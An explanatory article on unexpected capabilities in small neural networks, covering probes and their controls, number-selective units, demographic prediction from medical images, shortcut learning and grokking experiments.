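# Unexpected capabilities in small neural networks, and what they show about surprising behaviour in deployed models

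## What counts as an unexpected capability in a small network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. A training program sets the weights by correcting them over many examples, and nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. So a network sometimes does things that its makers neither asked for nor foresaw. Researchers have repeatedly documented this in small or narrow networks, mostly classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes.

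Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights and also develop abilities their makers did not foresee. These abilities have larger consequences than those in small networks and are much harder to study. A researcher can retrain a small classifier from scratch hundreds of times, look through all its training data, and in a few cases explain what every weight does.

### How a digit classifier works

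Experiments on small networks usually use MNIST, a collection of digits handwritten by American census workers and high-school students. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers as input. It then classifies the image as one of the ten digits.

*HalfNet* (2026) uses a typical small design, with 784 inputs, 64 hidden units and ten outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Each output unit then takes a weighted sum of the 64 hidden values. The ten results are the logits, one raw score per digit. Counting the constants, the network has 50,890 adjustable numbers. ("Parameters" is the strict word for weights and constants together; most people just say weights.)

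A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the logit for "7" is 2, the logit for "1" is 1 and the other eight are 0. Softmax gives 41% to "7", 15% to "1" and about 5.5% to each of the rest. The loss measures how bad that answer is. The standard choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct digit. If the image is a 7, the loss is 0.90. A network that gave every digit 10% would have a loss of 2.30.

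Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight, the program calculates how a tiny change would affect the loss (the gradient), then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The gradient for a logit is the probability given to its digit, minus one if that digit is correct. In the example, training pushes the logit for "7" up with a strength of 0.59 and the logit for "1" down with a strength of 0.15. The program uses the chain rule to calculate the gradients for all the weights from those for the logits. Many training programs also add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the loss gradient keeps counteracting the decay. Training does not directly use accuracy, which is the share of images where the correct digit has the largest logit.

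A network can classify every training image correctly and still fail on new ones. In *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018), three-layer networks reached zero training error after 800 passes over 50,000 MNIST images, though their final losses differed. The study also included a network trained on random labels. Random labels follow no general rule, so the network could succeed on the training images only by memorising which label goes with each image. Researchers therefore judge a network on a test set kept out of training.

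A number called the random seed determines a network's random starting weights. *Model Zoos* (2022) points out that networks with the same design and training data but different starting weights turn out differently after training. A surprising capability seen in only one network may therefore be a chance result of its seed.

To see what information a network holds, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes. To probe the digit network, a researcher would freeze its weights, record the 64 hidden values for each image, and train the probe to predict something from those values alone.

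### From eight weights to tens of millions

The documented cases vary widely in size. The smallest are in *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on explaining neural networks mathematically. One network with ten parameters receives two numbers and picks the position of the smaller, with about one error in 13,000 tries. ARC considers this network fully understood. A related network with 432 parameters finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, and ARC still cannot fully explain it after substantial effort.

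The largest networks in this group are image classifiers such as AlexNet, a 2012 network with 60 million weights that sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. They aren't tiny, but they belong with the digit classifiers because they are narrow networks that do one job with a fixed list of answers. This makes it fairly clear what their makers did and did not train them to do.

### Next-word prediction as classification

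A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic training task is to predict the next token. It is therefore a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary. Rogers and Luccioni (2023) mention this in passing in *Position*, and Wu and Papyan (2024) base a study on it in *Linguistic Collapse*. The final step is the same as in the digit network. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers and computes each token's logit as a weighted sum of those numbers. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, and cross-entropy measures the prediction error during training.

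Wu and Papyan trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories use 29,233 different tokens. A blind guess at a token is right once in 29,233 times and gives a loss of 10.3, compared with 2.3 for a blind guess at a digit. Full-size models choose among even more tokens, about 50,000 for GPT-2 and 128,000 for Llama 3.1.

This shared form makes it possible to compare digit classifiers with language models, but findings may not carry over because language data are much messier. There are more classes than values in the model's internal list. The classes are also badly unbalanced. In TinyStories, a token has 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Over half of the text sequences start with "Once upon a time", and only three-quarters of those continue with a comma, so no model could get every next token right.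 Most language models are also trained on their data for only a few passes. The last two differences matter most for surprises that depend on memorisation, because they prevent a language model from fitting every training label, as a digit classifier can.

Language models learn to predict the next token in text that includes arithmetic, translations and chess moves. Saying that nobody trained a language model for a capability is therefore a much looser claim than saying it of a network whose only labels were ten digits.

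### Kinds of surprise

"Unexpected" covers at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

- An ability nobody trained for. The labels concern one property of the input, and the network turns out to pick up another. Suppose a probe on the digit classifier could tell whether a census worker or a student had written the digit. No label mentions the writer, but the idea isn't far-fetched, since crossed sevens are far more common in the students' handwriting.
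- An ability that arrives abruptly or late. The makers wanted it and trained for it, and the surprise is in the timing. The best-known case is grokking, in which good performance on unseen examples comes long after the network has memorised its training examples.
- A side effect of training on something else. A network gets better at one task, or takes on some trait, after training on examples that seem to have nothing to do with it.

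A single result can fall under more than one of these categories. A side effect is puzzling when the training examples don't seem to contain the information needed for the ability. Handwriting style, by contrast, is present in the pixels, so any network could learn it from them.

The most famous term in this area, "emergent", fits none of the three exactly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, for example, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the one with 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until the one with 68 billion.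 *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes this definition as the one academics use most.

This definition compares networks of different sizes without considering training time or intention. It therefore excludes grokking in a network of fixed size, abilities nobody trained for that small and large networks share, and side effects that appear at every size. It also includes abilities that people trained for on purpose. For example, Wei and colleagues list the ability to follow new instructions after training on other instructions, which at first worked only in models with at least 68 billion weights. They acknowledge that other teams soon got similar behaviour from models with 11 billion and 1.3 billion. The lowest threshold in their list is 40 million weights, for eight-digit addition with written-out steps, so most small networks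 are below the range the definition was made for. Researchers also dispute how much of the sudden improvement comes from the way the tests are scored.

Rogers and Luccioni found at least four meanings of "emergent" in use. They questioned the everyday one most, an ability that the model has without explicit training for it. Either the training data held no examples of the ability, or it did and the developers didn't know. To show that there were no examples, someone has to search the data. That is impossible for commercial models with undisclosed data, and Rogers and Luccioni argue that nobody has a proper method even for open models. A person can search a training set of 60,000 labelled digits, which is probably the best reason to study surprises in small networks first.

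*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) also objects that sudden changes with quite different causes are all called emergent. Berti and colleagues favour a stricter test, taken from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, under which an ability is most convincingly emergent when researchers can find a compact internal mechanism that explains it. Most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested this way.

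### What shows that a surprise is real

A forecast recorded before the result is better evidence that a capability was unexpected than a claim made afterwards. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers registered numerical predictions about how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave in use. They filed a first version before the model's release and a revised one on 20 April 2026, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. Even so, they later found a coding error in some of the forecasts and a registered baseline rate of 74 incidents per 100,000 turns that should have been 267.7. Outsiders cannot catch such errors when the expectation exists only in the researchers' memory.

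A network's score must also be better than chance. Guessing randomly among ten digits scores about 10%, but a better baseline for MNIST is a network that always answers "1", which scores 11.35% because ones are slightly over-represented in the test set. A random guesser's score typically varies by about 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 images, so 13% would be a real effect. On 100 images it varies by about three points, so 13% could easily be luck.

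Searching for an effect in many places makes false positives more likely. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots of "activity" that tracked the emotions shown. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result in a language model with random weights, where internal signals across the layers correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. A standard correction removes that result. The paper argues that the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but unremarkable compared with an untrained network.

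Even an untrained network can be surprisingly useful for classifying handwritten digits. Alain and Bengio found that a linear classifier makes about 8% errors on raw MNIST pixels, but about 2% on the features of an untrained network. McDonnell, Tissera and colleagues (2015), in *Fast, Simple and Accurate Handwritten Digit Classification*, got below 1% with a method that uses largely random hidden weights and fits the output layer. Random weights combine the pixels in many different ways, and with enough combinations a simple classifier can tell the digits apart. So when a probe identifies the digit from a trained network's features with 98% accuracy, that accuracy isn't evidence that training put the information there.

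Testing an untrained network as a control can reveal that a capability did not originate in training. Networks trained only to recognise objects contain units that respond most strongly to a particular number of items. But Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, found such units in an AlexNet whose weights they had shuffled at random. A shuffled network keeps the trained network's mix of weight values, so it is not quite the same as one that was never trained. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports number-selective units in a network before any training, including units tuned to zero items. The untrained units tended to be tuned to the smallest and largest numbers, and their responses varied more than those of trained units. Training seems to have sharpened the number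 tuning rather than created it, which is less surprising.

The probe needs its own control, because a flexible probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label and trained the same probe on those labels. Only the probe could have learned them. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the random one has a selectivity of five points, so its 97% is weak evidence about the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents this comparison as the check on high probe accuracy.

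These controls sometimes overturn a finding. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and used linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, only slightly better than probes on a network with random weights, so that test gave no good evidence that the network had learned to represent the board. Such checks also take little computation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 20 randomised copies are enough for a result to pass the usual 5% threshold of significance.

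A probe that beats every control still shows only that the information is present in the network's internal activity. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the answer changes. Some methods of this kind have produced tidy explanations even for networks with random weights.

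## Case reports: classifiers that picked up information nobody asked for

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, describes one of the earliest cases and popularised the usual way of training networks with hidden layers. The researchers invented an English family tree and an Italian one, with the same structure and twelve people in each. Their network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to pick out the right relatives from the 24 people. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained nothing about nationality or age. Information about the person had to pass through six hidden units. After training on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, one of these units distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the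 branch of the family. The network also got the four remaining facts right.

Representing generation helps the network with the task, although nobody asked for it. An aunt is one generation above her niece or nephew, so a network that represents generation can rule out many of the answers. In later cases, it is much harder to tell why a network holds certain information, or whether the network uses it.

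### Number units in an object classifier

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network on 1.2 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. It correctly named the object in 49.9% of 50,000 new photographs, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. They then removed the part that names objects and showed the rest of the network 336 pictures, each containing between 1 and 30 dots.

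More dots usually cover more of a picture, so a unit might seem to respond to number when it is responding to area. To separate the two, the researchers used three types of picture. One had dots of roughly equal size, one kept the total area and spacing of the dots constant, and one had varied shapes inside an outline of fixed size. They counted a unit as number-selective if its response differed significantly with the number of dots but not with the type of picture. Of the 37,632 units in the last layer they examined, 3,601 (9.6%) met both conditions. Each responded most to one number and progressively less to numbers further away, much like "number neurons" in monkeys. Almost a third responded most to a single dot.

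The researchers then trained a small extra network to judge, from the responses of these units alone, whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time on new pictures, compared with 50% by chance. Like people and monkeys, it made more mistakes when the two numbers were close together and when both were large. Peter Gordon, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American in *An AI System Spontaneously Develops Baby-Like Ability to Gauge Big and Small* that the network was only comparing low-level features such as lines, angles and shading, and was "not really picking up number".

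A more damaging reply was that number units can appear without training. Jang and colleagues had found them in a network with shuffled weights, and Gwangsu Kim and colleagues, from the same laboratory, then found them in untrained networks with random starting weights. KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) summarises the second study. The units' responses were good enough to compare numbers even when the total area or size of the dots was misleading. Kim and colleagues traced the tuning to earlier layers, where some units happen to respond more as dots are added and others less. Combining the two kinds can produce a unit that responds most to a number in between. Trained networks may develop their tuning differently, since Nasr and colleagues had found few such rising or falling units in the last three layers of their network (0.5% to 2.3%),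 and silencing them left the number tuning largely unchanged.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, went further and denied that the object classifier had any number sense. They repeated the original study's test with more pictures for each combination of number and picture type. With seven pictures, as in the original study, 9.6% of units passed. With 20, about 2% passed, and with 80, none did. In an untrained network, 12.8% of units passed the original test, more than in the trained one, and that share also shrank quickly as they added pictures.

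Their conclusion probably goes too far. If the responses were pure noise, only about 1% of units should pass a test with a significance threshold of 0.01. The decline more likely comes from the other half of the criterion, which requires no significant difference between picture types. A test with few pictures can easily miss a real difference that a test with more pictures would detect. If so, the larger test shows that no unit responds to number regardless of what the dots look like, but many units may still carry some information about number. When Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to count the dots, 68.4% of its units passed, and about 60% still passed even with 100 pictures per combination. But that network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when the sizes of the dots varied by 50% more than in training.

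Training seems to matter more for realistic pictures than for dots. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* compared a trained AlexNet with an untrained network and found that how groups of units encoded the number of objects in a scene depended on training. The paper suggests that a network has to separate objects from their background before it can represent their number, which is trivial for dots and hard for photographs. The number units that arise without number training may not be the basis for later learning. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, researchers trained a network on numbers after it had learned to recognise objects. This training completely reorganised its number coding, and the original number units were not critical to the result.

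### Sex from a photograph of the retina

In the other well-known medical cases, researchers trained networks directly to predict the property in question, and the images unexpectedly contained the information needed to predict it.

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes neural networks trained to predict several facts about a patient from photographs of the back of the eye. The photographs came from 284,335 patients, most of them in an American screening programme for diabetic eye disease and the rest in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each network had 22 million weights, and the researchers averaged the predictions of ten networks.

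The researchers measured success on yes-or-no questions with the AUC ("area under the curve"). For sex, the AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man than to a randomly chosen woman. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network would score 1. The networks reached 0.97 in both groups of test patients, one of 12,026 people and one of 999. Their age predictions in the British group were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age.

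The networks were much worse at predicting other properties. The AUC for smoking was 0.71, and the predictions of body mass index were only slightly better than always guessing the average. These weaker results are mildly reassuring, because they suggest that the method does not simply find whatever researchers look for. Both groups of test patients came from the same two programmes as the training patients, so the study did not test the networks in a new setting. But it is hard to think of a quirk of a camera or clinic that would reveal a patient's sex so reliably.

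To locate the information in the eye, the team mapped the regions that mattered most to each prediction. Ophthalmologists examined 100 images without knowing which prediction the maps belonged to. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. For age, smoking and blood pressure, they highlighted blood vessels. However, the maps came from separate, smaller networks that were less accurate, so they are indirect evidence about the networks that scored 0.97. *Mask of Truth* (2025), which also used photographs of the retina, points out that a network may focus on the right region and still rely on the wrong feature within it. The maps are therefore a reason to examine the optic disc, but they don't show how it differs between men and women.

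### Recorded race from X-rays

Doctors know that age and sex affect the body in ways that show on scans. Race was more surprising, because radiologists generally believed that nobody could tell it from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using three large collections of chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta.

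The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 on new images from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two collections. Networks trained on other kinds of image had AUCs of up to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers then tested many possible explanations. In some tests, they gave a simple model only a suspected confounder, such as body mass index, and measured how well it predicted race.

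| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels (Boston) | 0.61 |
| Disease labels (Stanford) | 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| The mammogram itself | 0.81 |
| The chest X-ray itself | 0.94–0.99 |

None of these predicts race nearly as well as the images do. The researchers also tried altering the X-rays. Because Black patients have higher bone density on average, they clipped the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, but the AUC stayed at 0.96 for Boston and 0.94 for Stanford. Networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it, and they did better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. After the team filtered out the coarse structure of the images, the radiologists among them could no longer tell that they were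 looking at X-rays, but networks trained on the filtered images still predicted race well. The result also held for networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single site, so differences between machines or hospitals did not explain it.

These tests make each explanation unlikely on its own, but they do not rule out a mixture of many weak cues, as Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge. Some controls were also imperfect. Clipping the brightest pixels may leave some bone visible. When the team trained a network on data in which diseases were equally distributed, the AUC was only 0.75. Disease might contribute more than the labels suggest, or the lower AUC might be a side effect of changing the training data.

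In two other studies, networks predicted race much less accurately. Jabbour and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.66 on chest X-rays from 1,296 patients, though Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the way those networks were pre-trained lowered the score. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The race predictions seemed to rely on known confounders, meaning other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations. The finding is therefore well supported for chest X-rays but doesn't extend to every kind of medical image.

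### Beer, beans and knees

In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling tested how far people should trust predictions from X-rays, such as a patient's race from a blurred image, as discoveries about the body. They trained networks to predict things that a knee X-ray cannot plausibly show. The networks "predicted" whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans, according to *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health. The team used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging reported an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans in *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

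These scores are too high to be luck. The researchers attribute them to shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is meant to test. The X-rays came from several clinics with different machines, and a network can recognise the clinic or the machine from the image.

A made-up example shows how small a difference between clinics can produce such a score. Suppose two clinics contribute equal numbers of patients, and half of all the patients eat beans. The first clinic treats 60% of the bean eaters and 40% of everyone else. A network that only recognises the clinic, and gives every patient at the first clinic a higher score, has an AUC of 0.60. That is close to the real score for beans, even though the knee in this example contains no information about diet.

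Hill and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts, for example by accounting for the clinic and the X-ray machine's manufacturer, but this helped only marginally. The networks picked up other patterns instead, and could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) adds that the bean predictions came with maps highlighting parts of the knee, just as the retinal predictions came with maps of the eye. Such maps highlight something whether or not the prediction makes medical sense.

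The knee study doesn't refute the retinal and X-ray findings, but it shows that a high AUC on patients from the same source is weak evidence for them, because a shortcut would produce it too. Transfer to other hospitals is better evidence, since their machines and local habits differ. Models that predict race from chest X-rays did transfer to other hospitals.

Networks trained for real diagnoses also take shortcuts. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists several documented cases. In one, networks used chest drains, a common treatment for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), as a sign of the disease. They may therefore recognise patients already being treated and miss those who still need treatment. In another, the scanner's identity predicted hip fracture labels perfectly. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a similar problem with the markers that show which side of the patient is left. The markers differ between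 hospitals, and between intensive care and outpatient clinics, so they indicate how ill a patient is likely to be.

### Recoverable information and used information

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, not to make diagnoses. They suggest that diagnostic networks "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race, because other studies had found that such networks perform worse for some racial groups. Hill and colleagues are more careful, writing that a network's ability to learn a variable doesn't mean that it will do so when trained for another task.

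Even if a diagnostic network does contain the information, it might not use it. Suppose the last hidden layer of a network has just two values. The value h₁ rises with the amount of fluid around the lungs, and h₂ is 1 for men and 0 for women. If the logit for "fluid" is

3h₁

then a probe can read the patient's sex from h₂ perfectly, but sex has no effect on the diagnosis. If the logit is

3h₁ + h₂

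then a man gets a higher score than a woman with the same amount of fluid. A probe gives the same result in both cases, but comparing the scores of men and women with the same amount of fluid would tell them apart.

*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* tested number units more directly, by removing the units tuned to empty pictures. This impaired the network's judgements of zero, which is evidence that its number judgements depend on these units. The result does not show whether the network also uses them to name objects, the only task it was trained for.

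In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, each to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or the absence of disease. Linear probes on the last hidden layer could recover age, race and sex to a considerable degree, whichever task the network was trained for. The networks had started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, so some of this information might have been recoverable before they were trained on any X-rays.

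The networks also missed disease more often in some groups than in others, with a gap of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Among networks trained with different settings, those from which more demographic information could be recovered tended to have larger gaps. For example, the correlation was 0.82 for age in networks that identify healthy patients, and 0.59 for sex in networks that detect collapsed lungs.

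This correlation suggests that the networks use the information, but something else might cause both. Better evidence comes from changing the training. One method penalises a network if its hidden layer reveals the patient's group. For detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary training left a gap of 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. The penalty could close the gap at about the same overall accuracy, as one would expect if the network had been using age as a shortcut. This result isn't conclusive, because a method that gives more weight to badly served groups, without trying to remove information about them, also closed the gap.

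Using demographic information is sometimes appropriate. As Yang and colleagues point out, sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, and a network that ignored it would perform worse. But a network may rely on an attribute more than its real effect on the disease justifies.

Another way to test for shortcuts is to hide part of the image. If a network can still diagnose a lung disease with the lungs covered, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays this way. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the scores on masked images showed no sign of a shortcut, and only further analysis hinted at one. So a clean result on one such test doesn't rule out a shortcut. *RoentMod* instead uses a generative model to alter chest X-rays, both to find shortcuts and to correct them.

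### What happens at a new hospital

A shortcut that works at one hospital may fail at another, so moving a network between hospitals also tests what it relies on. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) describes earlier studies which found that networks for detecting pneumonia did much worse at some hospitals than at others, and that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on confounders.

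Yang and colleagues tested their Boston networks on X-rays from five other collections, gathered in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Overall accuracy carried over well, and networks that did better in Boston usually did better elsewhere too.

Fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the gap between age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap elsewhere. But for a collapsed lung, the correlation for groups defined by sex and race was −0.50, so the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive correlation below 0.5. The results for race depend on one outside collection, from Stanford, because the others do not record race.

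A network trained at Stanford to recognise healthy patients was about equally likely to wrongly call sick men and sick women healthy there. In Boston it made this mistake more often for both sexes, but the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and only 0.8 for men. It would therefore have missed illness more often in women than in men in Boston, despite looking fair at Stanford.

A hospital choosing among networks usually can't know how each will behave on its own patients. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing, across 42 combinations of outside collection, diagnosis and patient characteristic. On average, choosing the network from which a probe could recover the least demographic information worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap where it was trained. This is probably the most practical result in the study, because it means a probe can give a hospital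 useful warning. The p-value reported for this comparison, about 10⁻⁹³, should not be taken literally. A rank test on 42 results per rule could not produce such a small number, so it apparently comes from resampling the same results 1,000 times. The 42 combinations also share many of the same patients.

Making networks fairer also had drawbacks. Among networks that identify healthy patients, those with a smaller gap between groups in missed illness tended to have a larger gap in how well their predicted probabilities matched reality. When patients were grouped by age, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.85.

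Yang and colleagues trained these networks for research, so the study doesn't show how often commercial products have the same problem. It might apply to many products. By May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. Yang and colleagues noted in 2023 that the agency did not require developers to test their networks on data from elsewhere. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead authors, advises hospitals to evaluate any outside model on their own patients first. *SHORTKIT-ML* raises a newer concern. Developers increasingly build many diagnostic tools on one large pre-trained network, and a shortcut in that network could end up in all of them.

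### How common these surprises are, and what causes them

Case reports don't show how common such surprises are, because researchers who look for a property and find nothing have less reason to publish. People heard about number units because Nasr and colleagues looked for them and found them. To estimate how common the surprises are, researchers would have to list properties in advance, test for all of them in many different networks, and report every failure. Yang and colleagues came closest with their 3,456 networks, but those networks share one basic design and one source of training images, and the researchers chose age, sex and race because earlier work had already shown that networks could predict them.

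The causes are even harder to establish. Gichoya and colleagues ran more than twenty kinds of experiment and could not isolate a feature that reveals race. In the knee study, when researchers blocked one shortcut, the networks used another. Researchers can't change only the patients' race, or only their bone density, in a set of real X-rays, because these vary together with many other things. The number units are the exception, because researchers could remove their supposed cause, training on objects, and the units still appeared.

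## Training experiments: abilities that arrive late or disappear

Researchers who make their own data and train a network from scratch can change one thing, train again, and see whether a surprising behaviour goes away, which nobody can do with a set of hospital X-rays. They have done this most thoroughly for two surprises about when abilities appear or disappear. One is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. In the other, a network gains the ability to learn from examples in its input, then loses it while training still seems to be going well.

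### A thousandfold delay

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fill in the blanks in tables of arithmetic results. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. For example, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 is 102, which is 97 plus 5. Leaving out division by zero, there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such divisions. The network trained on half of them and was tested on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5.

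The network was a transformer, the design used in today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, and components called attention heads let each position collect information from earlier ones. The network had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

The network got nearly all the training divisions right within 1,000 steps (updates of its weights). Its accuracy on the test divisions barely improved until about step 100,000, and the test loss rose for most of that time before starting to fall again. Test accuracy became nearly perfect only after close to a million steps. Someone who stopped at step 10,000 would reasonably have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples.

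This run is extreme partly because Power and colleagues turned off weight decay to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used weight decay, which more than halved the data needed compared with most other training methods they tried. Generalisation typically came late for all the operations the networks could learn, but only when the training set was close to the smallest that worked. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

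"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" measured the effect of data size on a task that combines two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so the full table of pairs has 14,400 entries. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to reach 99% test accuracy by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points makes training take five to eight times as long. The time needed to memorise the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Within a range of training set sizes, the network with less data still reached 100% test accuracy but took much longer, whereas less data usually lowers a network's final accuracy.

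The networks failed to generalise on some operations within 100,000 training steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training examples, even when those made up 95% of the table. Yet they did learn a rule that looks stranger, which divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even. Longer training might have turned some of the failures into successes. The famous division run had barely begun to generalise by 100,000 steps, although it was trained without weight decay, which helps networks generalise.

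### Producing the delay and removing it

Digit classifiers don't normally generalise late, but in *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced this delay in a three-layer network. They trained it on 1,000 MNIST images instead of 60,000 and multiplied its random starting weights by a constant, which was 9 in some runs. The network quickly fitted the training images, but its accuracy on new digits improved much later. As in the arithmetic experiments, the delay grew rapidly as the training set shrank towards a minimum size.

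Over a range of settings, the wait was also inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, so halving the decay doubled the wait. Liu and colleagues found the same relationship for modular addition.

A network that judged whether film reviews were positive showed a weaker delay. With 1,000 reviews and starting weights six times the usual size, it memorised the reviews within 100 steps but began to generalise only at around step 1,000. A network with ordinary starting weights showed no delay, but it also had no weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights. A network that predicted a property of molecules also showed a delay when its starting weights were three times the usual size. Neither version of that network used weight decay, so something else in the training must have pushed it towards the general solution.

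Liu and colleagues also nearly removed the delay in generalisation when a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113. In ordinary training, the model's weight norm (the overall size of its weights) rose while the model memorised, then fell below its starting value as the model generalised. In a second run, they made the starting weights a fifth smaller and rescaled them after every step to keep the norm constant. Training and test accuracy improved together in that run.

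So grokking can occur on tasks other than arithmetic, and networks can learn arithmetic without it. It depends on settings the experimenter controls, especially the amount of data, the size of the starting weights and the strength of weight decay. It is also less common than its fame suggests. To produce it in a digit classifier, Liu and colleagues had to discard 98% of the images and use starting weights that nobody would normally choose.

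Networks trained on arithmetic tables do generalise late with standard starting weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how well a network can perform before it finds the structure of the task. On MNIST, poor internal features still give about 95% accuracy. In modular arithmetic, a network without the right structure can only guess at unseen problems, so its accuracy improves dramatically when it finds that structure. Researchers have since worked out the algorithm these networks learn.

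### Depth, weight decay and luck

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) varied these settings one family at a time on addition modulo 97. They trained on 20% of the 9,409 possible pairs and defined the delay as the number of steps between reaching 99% training accuracy and reaching 99% test accuracy.

In one experiment, the same two-layer network was trained five times, changing only the random seed. Four runs generalised after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps. The fifth had not generalised when training stopped at 400,000 steps. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how long grokking takes, or whether it will happen at all.

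In the first of these runs, test accuracy was about 20% during the wait before the sudden rise. Manir and Rupa call this "near chance", but guessing among 97 answers gives about 1%, so the network had evidently learned something general well before the rise.

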